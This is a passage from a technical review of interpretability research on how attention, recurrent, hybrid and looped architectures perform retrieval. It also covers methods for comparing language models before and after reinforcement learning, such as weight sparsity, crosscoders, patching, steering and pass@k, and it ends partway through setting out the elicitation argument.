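Li and Webb next changed the architecture, using a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate stayed at 100% when every position had its own MLP weights, and also when queries, keys and values shared one matrix. It was about 90% when a small network computed the attention scores. A network with no attention, which passed all the input words together through MLP layers, had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. On a second task, which required matching two names with their attributes, both the transformer and the network without attention had flip rates of 100%.

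Attention is therefore not necessary for these two tasks in either of the first two senses. Li and Webb's evidence doesn't support their more general conclusion that data diversity, rather than architecture, is the main driver of symbolic computation in neural networks. In their three-word patterns, the answer is always the fourth or fifth word of the prompt, so the network only has to choose between two fixed positions, whereas in ordinary text the relevant word could be anywhere. The network without attention accepts at most 16 tokens and has separate weights for each position, so it would have to learn the same comparison again for every pair of positions. The transformers also developed only the first of the three kinds of head found in Llama, and applied the rule differently.

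One of their own results shows that architecture matters too, because the size of the network determined which solution it learned first. With a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it reached 95% accuracy, whereas a two-layer transformer trained on the same data had a flip rate of 96%. The 12-layer transformer developed the symbolic mechanism only after much longer training.

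A harder task may explain why MixiT failed at retrieval when Li and Webb's networks did not. MixiT had to search up to 30 pairs after training on 40,000 examples, while Li and Webb's networks chose between two pairs after training on millions of prompts. It would be more informative to train attention-free networks on lists of different lengths and then test them on longer ones.

### What recurrent and hybrid models use

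Existing recurrent models can retrieve information without attention, seemingly in much the same way as transformers. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a "gather" head collects each answer option at the option's last token, and an "aggregate" head then picks out the right one. They found the same two steps in recurrent models, but there the steps are less sharply focused and spread over more components.

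Bick and colleagues trained recurrent layers to imitate each layer of Llama separately and assembled them into one model. It scored 64% on tests of general knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Restoring one of Llama's attention heads raised the MMLU score to 44%, and restoring a second raised it to 50%. These results don't show that recurrent layers are unable to do the task, because a cut-down version of Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, scored 52% with only four retrieval channels left in its last two layers.

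Hybrid models combine many recurrent layers with a few attention layers, partly to save memory on long texts. When Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2 7B, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its general knowledge score stayed at about 70%. Zamba2 clearly uses attention for retrieval, but its recurrent layers might have learned to do more of the retrieval if the model had no attention layers.

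In hybrid models, recurrent layers can determine what the attention layers retrieve. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 9B, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. They then replaced the output of three middle recurrent layers at the last position with the output from a prompt that asked about another word. In 99% of cases, the model gave the other word's partner. When they removed this output instead, the next attention layer almost stopped attending to the right pair, but the model still answered correctly because later attention layers compensated.

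Removing the output of the first three recurrent layers reduced retrieval accuracy from 100% to 1%, even though all the attention layers were intact. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the recurrent part of these layers with a linear map that processed each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%. The trained model therefore needs some early processing of each token for retrieval, but that processing doesn't have to be recurrent. The same replacement raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so predicting text requires more from these layers than retrieval does.

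In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied questions that need two lookups. For example, the prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and then asks where the ball is. They copied the last position's vector into a prompt where Alice was somewhere else. Before a certain attention layer, the copied vector made the model favour Alice's new location, so the vector encoded "Alice" rather than the answer. After that layer, it made the model favour the original answer. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention layers did about 95% of this conversion from name to location, although they make up only four of the 28 layers that move information between positions.

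Recurrent layers can also do some of the retrieval. Kale and colleagues changed a fact in the memory of recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids showed this effect. Some hybrids may also use retrieval mechanisms that researchers haven't yet identified. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that nearly half the predictions of RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite 4.0 1B didn't fit the positional, lexical or reflexive mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues described.

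*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect hybrid models to keep some attention. Linear recurrent layers learned to recall information from the input far more slowly than attention did, and models needed attention for recall beyond a few hundred tokens. The paper predicts that even much longer training won't close this gap for very long texts. This prediction is about how the layers learn, so a better training method or recurrent design could still overturn it.

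### Reusing the same layers

A standard transformer has different weights in every layer, while a looped model applies the same block of layers several times. Researchers can therefore use looped models to test whether a task needs different layers or only more steps. For state tracking, more steps are enough in principle. For an input of length n, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times and then applies nine final layers, with the same weights for every length. Reusing layers can also help with stored facts, as it did in the two-hop experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

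*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each pass through the looped block often repeats the stages of an ordinary transformer. This was true both of models trained with loops from the start and of ordinary models converted later. It suggests that a layer's function depends more on its position in the block than on how many layers have already run. Attention patterns also stabilized over successive passes, so later passes may change less.

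Researchers can vary the number of passes without changing the weights. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) varies it from one to four in the Ouro models and up to eight in converted versions of Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B. This isolates the effect of repetition in a trained model, but like other ablations it can't show what the task requires. A model trained to use four passes might fail after one, even if another model could learn to do the same task in one. More passes also don't necessarily improve predictions, and *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) questions the assumption that they do.

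A looped model can skip some of its passes. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate a late state from the state after the first pass. In one model with 12 passes, the predictor estimates the state after pass 11, and the model then runs only the last pass. On Wikipedia text, this gave a lower error than using a predictor of the same size to produce the output directly from the state after the first pass. Skipping passes should be harder on long state-tracking problems. If the conjecture about fixed-depth circuits is right, no predictor of fixed depth can replace the skipped passes for problems of every length.

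## How to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so researchers can compare each layer, head and neuron in the base model with its counterpart in the tuned model.

Suppose a base model answers sums immediately, but the model trained with reinforcement learning often writes "Let me check" and corrects itself. The new behaviour must come from the changed weights, but the changes could produce it in several ways.

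| What changed | In the example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Some numbers in the matrices differ | Compare the two sets of weights |
| How often or how strongly a feature is active | A "possible mistake" feature responds to more sums | Measure the feature in both models on the same text |
| The connections between features | The feature responds as before but now promotes "check" | Compare the feature's effects on later components |
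| The text that the model has written so far | The tuned model writes out its working, and the base model would also have checked such a text | Run both networks on both models' text |

### Comparing weights

The simplest comparison counts how many of the n weights changed:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / n

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found sparsities of 68.5 to 96% in published models, though they count as RL some methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. They also measured how the changes were spread over the layers and the rank of each matrix's change, which is the number of independent directions it involves. Nearly all matrices changed, and the changes had almost full rank.

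These counts depend on how the computer stores the weights. Most models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values are further apart for larger numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. But near 0.001, neighbouring values are only about 0.0000076 apart, so their count misses a real change of one step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead treat a weight w as unchanged if its new value w′ satisfies

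|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|)

In bfloat16, a weight passes this test only if its value is identical before and after training. By this measure, RL left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged.

Even an exact count of changed weights can miss changes that training was making, because the training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight and rounds it to bfloat16 to run the model. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, calculate that a typical weight of 0.025 has to move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes. At the low learning rates common in RL, one training step moves it by about 0.000001, so the rounded value changes only after around 60 steps in the same direction. After four steps, 98.8% of the rounded weights in a small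 model were unchanged, compared with 90.8% in a 16-bit format with finer spacing. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. A weight that is unchanged in bfloat16 is the same when the model runs, but training may still have been pushing it to change.

Researchers can also compare a weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along its main directions. *ISO* (2026) compares two models tuned from Qwen2.5 14B and reports that RL hardly changed these values, while supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses did change them. But rotating a matrix changes what it computes without changing its singular values. Comparing weights can show where a network changed and by how much, but not what the changes do.

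### One feature dictionary for both models

Researchers can't find out which features RL changed by training a sparse autoencoder on each model and looking for features that appear in only one, because the autoencoders can learn different features even when the models are identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared. A researcher using this method might therefore conclude that 70% of the tuned model's features were new even if RL had changed nothing.

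In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the unmatched features reflect small subspaces that recur across training runs, so they aren't simply noise. Each dictionary divides these subspaces differently, just as two maps of the same city could use differently rotated grids, so that no line on one matches a line on the other.

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary on both models. For each token, it encodes the two models' vectors together as one set of feature activations f_j, and then reconstructs each vector with that model's own directions:

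h_base ≈ b_base + sum over j of f_j × d_j,base

h_tuned ≈ b_tuned + sum over j of f_j × d_j,tuned

If only the tuned model uses feature j, d_j,base should have a length of zero. Researchers therefore score each feature as

score_j = ½ × (1 + (‖d_j,tuned‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,tuned‖, ‖d_j,base‖))

A score of 1 means the feature appears only in the tuned model, 0 means it appears only in the base model, and 0.5 means its direction has the same length in both.

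Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this score can label a feature as new when it isn't. To keep few features active, the standard crosscoder adds a penalty for each one:

penalty_j = f_j × (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

If the base model uses a feature only weakly, the penalty can shrink the feature's direction in the base model to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a tuned-only feature. If the concept has an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, one shared feature adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. The two separate features add 1 each, for the same total, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

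To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that seems to exist only in the tuned model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's vectors. They divide this by the multiple that best fits the tuned model's vectors. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They applied versions of this test to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only features failed.

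A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of text worked better. Splitting a concept into two features then takes up two places instead of one, so training discourages it. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed. But it still can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the crosscoder to three models to compare the base model with one version trained by RL and another trained by supervised fine-tuning. This crosscoder uses the standard kind of penalty, so it may mislabel features in the same ways.

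Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduce a simpler method, Fixed-SAE Track, in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. They pool vectors from the base model and all saved versions from the RL run, train one ordinary sparse autoencoder on them, and freeze it. Each feature has the same direction in every version, so its activations are directly comparable. However, the autoencoder left about half of the variation in the vectors unexplained, and the method can't detect changes in that half.

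### When a feature's mean activation doubles

Du and colleagues measure a feature's drift as its mean activation after training minus its mean before. They also record how often the feature is active, because the mean alone is ambiguous. In this invented example, the "possible mistake" feature's mean doubles in two different ways:

| | Share of tokens where active | Average activation when active | Mean activation |
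|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Tuned model, version A | 40% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Tuned model, version B | 20% | 6 | 1.2 |

In version A, the feature is active on more tokens. In version B, it is as common as before tuning but twice as strong. The change in version B might not be specific to this feature, since all the tuned model's vectors could have become longer. Minder and colleagues found longer vectors in the chat version of Gemma, so it's worth checking whether unrelated features grew by the same factor.

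If each model's activations come from its own answers, they may differ because the tuned model wrote more sums with possible mistakes, rather than because it responds differently to the same text.

### Running both models on identical text

Researchers can separate a changed network from changed text by teacher forcing. They feed a finished text through a network and record its activations and predictions at every position, without letting it choose any of the tokens. A full comparison runs both networks on both models' answers. The invented results below give the feature's mean activation:

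| | Base model's text | Tuned model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Tuned network | 0.7 | 1.2 |

When each model is run on its own text, the mean doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. On either text, the tuned network's mean is only 0.1 higher than the base network's. Switching to the tuned model's text raises the mean by 0.5 in both networks, so the text accounts for five-sixths of the increase. The effects of the network and the text aren't always additive. If the mean were 1.2 for the tuned network on its own text and 0.6 for the other three combinations, the increase would occur only with both the new network and the new text.

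The effect of the text is still a result of RL. Making the model slightly more likely to start with "First" instead of a number can lead to a much longer answer, which the rest of the network may then process largely as it would have before RL.

Du and colleagues measure drift at the last token of the prompt, where every version of the model has read the same text. Differences in the text therefore can't explain the drift, but this method misses differences that arise only while the model is writing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related method for dictionaries. Researchers start with a sparse autoencoder for the base model and continue training it on the base model with the fine-tuning data, then on the tuned model with the original data, and finally on the tuned model with the fine-tuning data. This helps them tell whether a change in a feature comes from the data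 or the model.

### Swapping activations and weights

Teacher forcing shows where two models differ, but not which differences affect the answer. Cross-model patching tests this by copying a component's output from the tuned model into the same component of the base model, while both process the same input. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced the method and found that patching one group of attention heads was enough for Llama 7B to match a fine-tuned version on an object-tracking task.

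Patching a component's output can transfer the new behaviour even if RL didn't change that component's weights. If training altered only layer 5, layer 20 would receive different inputs and so produce different outputs. Copying layer 20's output could then transfer the new behaviour, while copying its weights would have no effect. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses both interventions. If patching a component's output has a large effect, the paper treats that component as a candidate for collecting or routing a signal that may have come from elsewhere.

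Patching selected directions can test a more specific explanation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model along a Fourier plane, similar to the circles that some small networks use for addition. This raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, so most of the improvement evidently came from elsewhere. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered 91 to 94% of the tuned model's performance. That result is harder to interpret, because the patch might carry over an answer that the tuned model had already computed.

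Minder and colleagues tested how much of the difference between the base and chat models their crosscoders captured. They took the base model's vectors at a middle layer, added the features that the crosscoder found in the chat model, and ran the chat model's remaining layers. This reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions by 59% over whole responses. Adding only the part of the chat model's vectors that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more, so a list of changed features can leave out a large part of what fine-tuning did.

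Researchers can also switch models partway through a text and have the second model continue from the first one's KV cache, the stored keys and values through which later tokens read earlier ones. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had a fine-tuned model process the prompt and its base model write the answer from that cache, then reversed the roles. If the base model shows the new behaviour, the fine-tuned model's cache is sufficient to produce it. If the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour when using the base model's cache, it relied on its own cache for that behaviour.

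The tuned model's stored values were both sufficient and necessary for answering in German and for refusing harmless requests. Patching the prompt had much less effect in either direction on extracting data in a fixed format, so the new weights mostly acted while the model was writing. Testing both directions matters because Llama's step-by-step reasoning transferred to the base model but also survived in the tuned model without its own stored values. These results come from narrow tasks, models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Fully fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on the stored values.

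### Comparing circuits edge by edge

To find out whether RL rewired a model, researchers can score every connection in both networks and compare the scores. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, treat each attention block and each MLP as a node. For a connection that adds the output O of one block to the input H of another, they estimate how much the prediction error would rise if they removed it:

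importance ≈ −(gradient of the error with respect to H) · O

If O is (2, 0) and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1), the importance is 0.6. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the importance scores for all connections.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean different wiring, because the score combines the size of the output with the network's sensitivity to it. The same is true of attribution graphs. In the earlier toy graph, "Dallas" had an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to "Texas", so it contributed 3. If that contribution doubled after training, the activation might have risen to 4, or the weight to 3. Only the weight change would be rewiring, and even that could reflect a head attending more to "Dallas".

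Zhang and colleagues used only questions that both models answered correctly and at similar length, and cut the answers to the same number of tokens. But they scored each model on its own answers, so their comparison mixes changes in the network with changes in the text. The error also differs, because each model predicts different words. Running both models on both sets of answers would separate these effects.

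### Steering the base model to imitate the tuned one

If RL mainly makes a model use its existing features more, adding those features to the base model should reproduce much of the improvement. Du and colleagues add the directions of a set S of strengthened features to the base model's residual stream:

x′ = x + α × (sum over f in S of d_f)

They try several values of α, because a weak push may do nothing and a strong one can destroy the model's ability to write. Because this method applies the same push throughout, it can't reproduce a change in when the model uses a feature.

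Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steer only at selected tokens:

1. They feed the tuned model's reasoning through the base model and find the positions where the two predict different next tokens.
2. A sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features assigns each of these positions to a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
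3. For each kind of step, they train a vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the tuned model's next token.
4. When the base model later solves new problems, the tuned model runs alongside it. Wherever the two disagree, the tuned model's activations determine which vector to add.

They then compute

gap recovered = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (tuned accuracy − base accuracy)

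A high score suggests that the base model already had the mechanisms for these steps and mainly learned from RL when to use them. It doesn't show that the base model could have solved the problems alone, because the tuned model still determines where to intervene. The vectors were also trained on the tuned model's tokens, though so few vectors could hardly contain the answers to new problems. A low score is harder to interpret, because training may have created new mechanisms or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their method may have failed to find the right vectors.

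### Controls

Steering and patching, like erasing a property, need a comparison with random directions, here of the same length. Venhoff and colleagues recovered about 77% of the gap in two RL-trained models by steering, while random vectors made the steered models worse than the base models. But beating random vectors is an easy test, as it was for erasure. In a stricter control, the researchers chose among the trained vectors at random and still recovered 20 to 28%. This suggests that part of the gain comes from pushing the model towards any kind of reasoning step. Steering at random positions removed the gain in the smaller model but left 28% in the larger one.

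A change seen after RL may also follow any further training on the same subject. Shi and colleagues therefore trained two versions of each base model on the same data, one with RL and one with supervised fine-tuning. This is much better than comparing published models trained on different data, but supervised fine-tuning still trains the model on a teacher's solutions, while RL trains it on its own. Another control is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best responses. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this, like RL, left most weights unchanged, which they attribute mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write.

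Versions saved during training show the order in which changes happened, which the first and last versions alone can't. The order matters because a feature that grows only after accuracy has stopped improving can't explain the earlier improvement. Du and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps for 600 steps, which gave them 13 versions including the base model. They also repeated the training with other datasets and RL algorithms, since a single run could change some features by chance.

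Finally, the scoring has to separate correct answers from correctly formatted ones. RL rewards often require the answer to appear inside a particular tag, so a base model can solve a problem and still get no credit. Du and colleagues report strict accuracy, which requires the right answer in the right format, lenient accuracy, which ignores the format, and the share of responses that use the format. If format and correctness are independent,

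strict accuracy = lenient accuracy × share with the right format

Suppose a model solves 30% of problems both before and after RL, but uses the required tag 10% of the time before and 60% after. Its strict accuracy rises from 3% to 18% although it has become no better at maths. Lenient accuracy alone can also mislead. In an earlier analysis, Du and colleagues used only lenient accuracy and very strong steering, and wrongly concluded that steering was useless or harmful. Measuring strict accuracy over a wider range of steering strengths showed that moderate steering had led the base model to put its answers in the required format.

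## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

Suppose RL fine-tuning raises a model's score on a maths test from 20% to 60%. This could be elicitation, where the model could already solve the extra problems and now uses that ability more often, or acquisition, where training built an ability the base model lacked.

Researchers usually test for elicitation by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

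pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@k is 0.1% for one attempt, 6% for 64, 64% for 1,024 and 99% for 5,000. A researcher who allows 64 attempts will probably conclude that RL taught the model to solve the problem, while one who allows 5,000 would conclude that the base model already could. Because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write any given solution, and no ability would count as acquired through RL.

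*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared several families of base models with their RL-trained versions in this way. It concluded that the base models could already produce all the reasoning paths that the RL-trained models used. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models often caught up when given many. The base models could even solve some problems that the RL-trained models could not.

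### Formatting features in a small model

Du and colleagues looked for signs of elicitation inside a model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, on maths problems for 600 steps and tracked its features with Fixed-SAE Track. The features changed gradually, and only about ten changed substantially. The largest change in any feature's mean activation rose from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27.

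The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. The changes were partly reproducible across four RL algorithms, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 between the lists of changes.

Du and colleagues measured the changes at the last token of the prompt, which may explain part of this pattern. At that position, the late layers mostly compute the first token of the answer, so a change in how answers begin would be especially visible.

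The team added the strengthened features' directions to the base model at layer 27 to test whether those features cause the improvement. Strict accuracy requires the right answer in the right format.

| | Strict accuracy | Accuracy ignoring format | Share in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base model, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

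Steering therefore reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, most of which came from formatting. In one example, the base model worked out the right answer, 7, but left out the required tag, while the RL-trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tag. The figures are consistent with a test of 120 questions, so the steered model would be only two correct answers ahead of the RL-trained one. Du and colleagues say in their summary that steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, which doesn't match this table.

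Worked examples in the prompt could also produce much of the same improvement as RL on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the examples raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the RL-trained model reached without examples. On the harder competition problems in MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL.

Longer training improved the answers as well as their format. The scores had stopped rising because the learning rate was falling, so the team trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and 98% of answers had the right format. The gain is 13 more correct answers on 120 questions, so its size is uncertain, but formatting can't explain it.

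The base model may already have been able to produce the new answers. In a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that the RL-trained version solved but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. With random sampling, the base model solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Because the base model could already solve these problems fairly often, the result provides little evidence about harder ones.

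Simple elicitation explains another experiment less well. Removing a group of arithmetic features from the RL-trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by only 0.008. But holding the arithmetic features at a fixed strength in the base model raised accuracy by just 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. These features stayed active as the RL-trained model wrote but faded in the base model, so when they are active probably matters as well as how strongly.

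An experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters can show that RL is able to raise a benchmark score mainly by fixing the format. It can't show that RL mainly does this in large models. A larger base model has more abilities for RL to elicit, but it also solves hard problems more often during training, so RL has more correct solutions to reinforce. The same kinds of formatting features grew stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the ablation tests on those models were inconclusive.

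### Small weight changes and stronger pathways

If RL only elicits abilities the model already has, one might expect it to change few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that most weights stayed the same, though the rounding of stored weights exaggerates this. They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs and scored slightly higher, with 72.2% against 69.8% on MATH-500 in one case.

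The base model also partly determines which weights change. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same base model but used different data and algorithms, and found that the changes fell in the same bands of rows and columns.

However, changing a small share of the weights is enough to build something new. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly from a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues found 86% of its weights unchanged, so about 94 billion changed. The share of weights that changes depends heavily on the training text. When models learned from pairs of better and worse answers unlike their own writing, only about 7% of weights stayed the same.

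*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that RL changes the most weights in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread evenly across layers. Du and colleagues saw the largest feature changes in the late layers, which matches neither pattern, but a changed weight in a middle layer also affects activations in later layers.

Zhang and colleagues scored the importance of connections in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters and found stronger and more varied activity after RL. On competition maths, the average importance of a connection rose by 13% in a Mistral model and 7% in a DeepSeek one. Importance was also less concentrated in a few connections and varied more from problem to problem. Apart from some exceptions on short excerpts, these changes were consistent in the three models that learned from answers they generated during training. They were weaker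 or inconsistent in the fourth, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that sampling varied answers makes a network use pathways that it barely used after supervised fine-tuning. That would be a form of elicitation, but new circuits could also raise the scores. Differences between the two models' answers may also explain some of the change.

### Directions and reasoning steps the base model already had

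Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they abandon one approach and try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced part of this behaviour to a direction in the base model Llama 3.1 8B. To find it, they ran the base model on text written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning. They averaged the base model's layer-10 activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, then subtracted the model's overall average activation.

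Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with one computed from the fine-tuned model's own activations, so the two models probably represent much the same thing along these directions. Because this direction didn't directly promote the word "wait", it may represent something more abstract.

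This result is partly elicitation and partly acquisition, since the direction already existed but its link to backtracking was new. The direction can't be the whole mechanism, because it was also active in much text without backtracking. Ward and colleagues studied only one model, which had learned by imitating reasoning rather than through RL, so the finding is only indirect evidence about RL.

RL and imitation may change models differently. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models at selected tokens, which closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap with four RL-trained models, but only 11% of the gap with four models trained to imitate a stronger one. For the 32-billion-parameter RL pair, steering raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the RL-trained model's 97.2%. The steering changed only about 12% of tokens, and they treat the result as evidence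 that RL mainly builds on what the base model already knows.

Steering worked less well on harder problems. On MATH-500, it recovered 50% of the gap for the 7-billion-parameter pair and 60% for the 32-billion-parameter pair. On another set of competition problems, it recovered about 49% for both. The RL-trained model still chose the steps. Knowing when to check a result or try another approach is a large part of being good at maths, so a model that learns this from RL has arguably acquired an ability.

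### Combining known skills

The clearest evidence that models acquire new skills during RL comes from tasks in which researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict what individual functions do to a string, then used RL to train it on problems that combine functions, such as g(f(x)). The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including combinations of more than two functions. This ability transferred to a different task for which the model had learned only the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

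Yuan and colleagues also found that RL on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. This may explain the poor results in *OMEGA* (2025), which used RL to train models on separate maths skills. The models usually did well on each skill but almost always failed on problems that combined two skills. Their accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

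The effect of RL also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) gave models up to 512 attempts per problem. When supervised fine-tuning had taught the component skills, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the model without RL even with many attempts. When supervised fine-tuning had covered the combined problems themselves, the model without RL caught up within 32 attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a symbol-rewriting task with fully known pretraining data, and its RL-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

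During RL, models learn some ways of combining skills sooner than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. RL helped with longer lists of numbers and with formula structures absent from training. But models learned formulas with two balanced halves before deeply nested ones, and they still struggled when most of the nesting was on the right.

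In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new strategies emerge from RL. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic in which it could work forwards from the start or backwards from the result. After RL on longer problems, models taught only one strategy levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards). A model taught both reached at least 95%, mostly because it learned during RL which strategy suited each problem. The strategies also became more reliable on longer problems, but this contributed less.

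### Longer training and larger models

Long RL runs might build abilities that short ones can't. In the 2025 ProRL project, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with RL. Du and colleagues cite it as evidence that prolonged training can expand the set of problems a model can solve. According to Zhu and colleagues, the training lasted more than 3,000 steps and covered maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It left 36 to 38% of weights unchanged, the lowest share among the RL-trained models they measured.

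*Composition-RL* (2026) tested skill composition in models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It trained them with RL on pairs of maths problems in which the second problem uses the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. The largest model solved 78.4% of these chains, compared with 58.5% after RL on ordinary problems. The smallest solved 69.4%, compared with 40.3%. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they show that chaining improved, but not that the base models were unable to chain problems.

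*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL to a trillion-parameter model. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept rising. The paper describes the early phase both as expanding what the model can solve and as unlocking abilities that were dormant after pretraining. Pass@1024 can't distinguish between these descriptions, because a dormant ability that appears less than once in a thousand attempts looks the same as a missing one.

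The stage of training at which RL starts may matter as much as size. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to a model taken from partway through pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL mainly made existing solutions more frequent. The supervised stage might already have taught the model what RL would otherwise have added.

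### The elicitation argument

The case for elicitation rests on four premises:

1. RL strengthens only answers that the model itself produces.
2. With enough attempts, the base model can solve nearly everything the RL-trained model can.
3. A model that sometimes solves a problem already has the ability to solve it.
4. The changes inside the model are small and mostly reuse existing parts.

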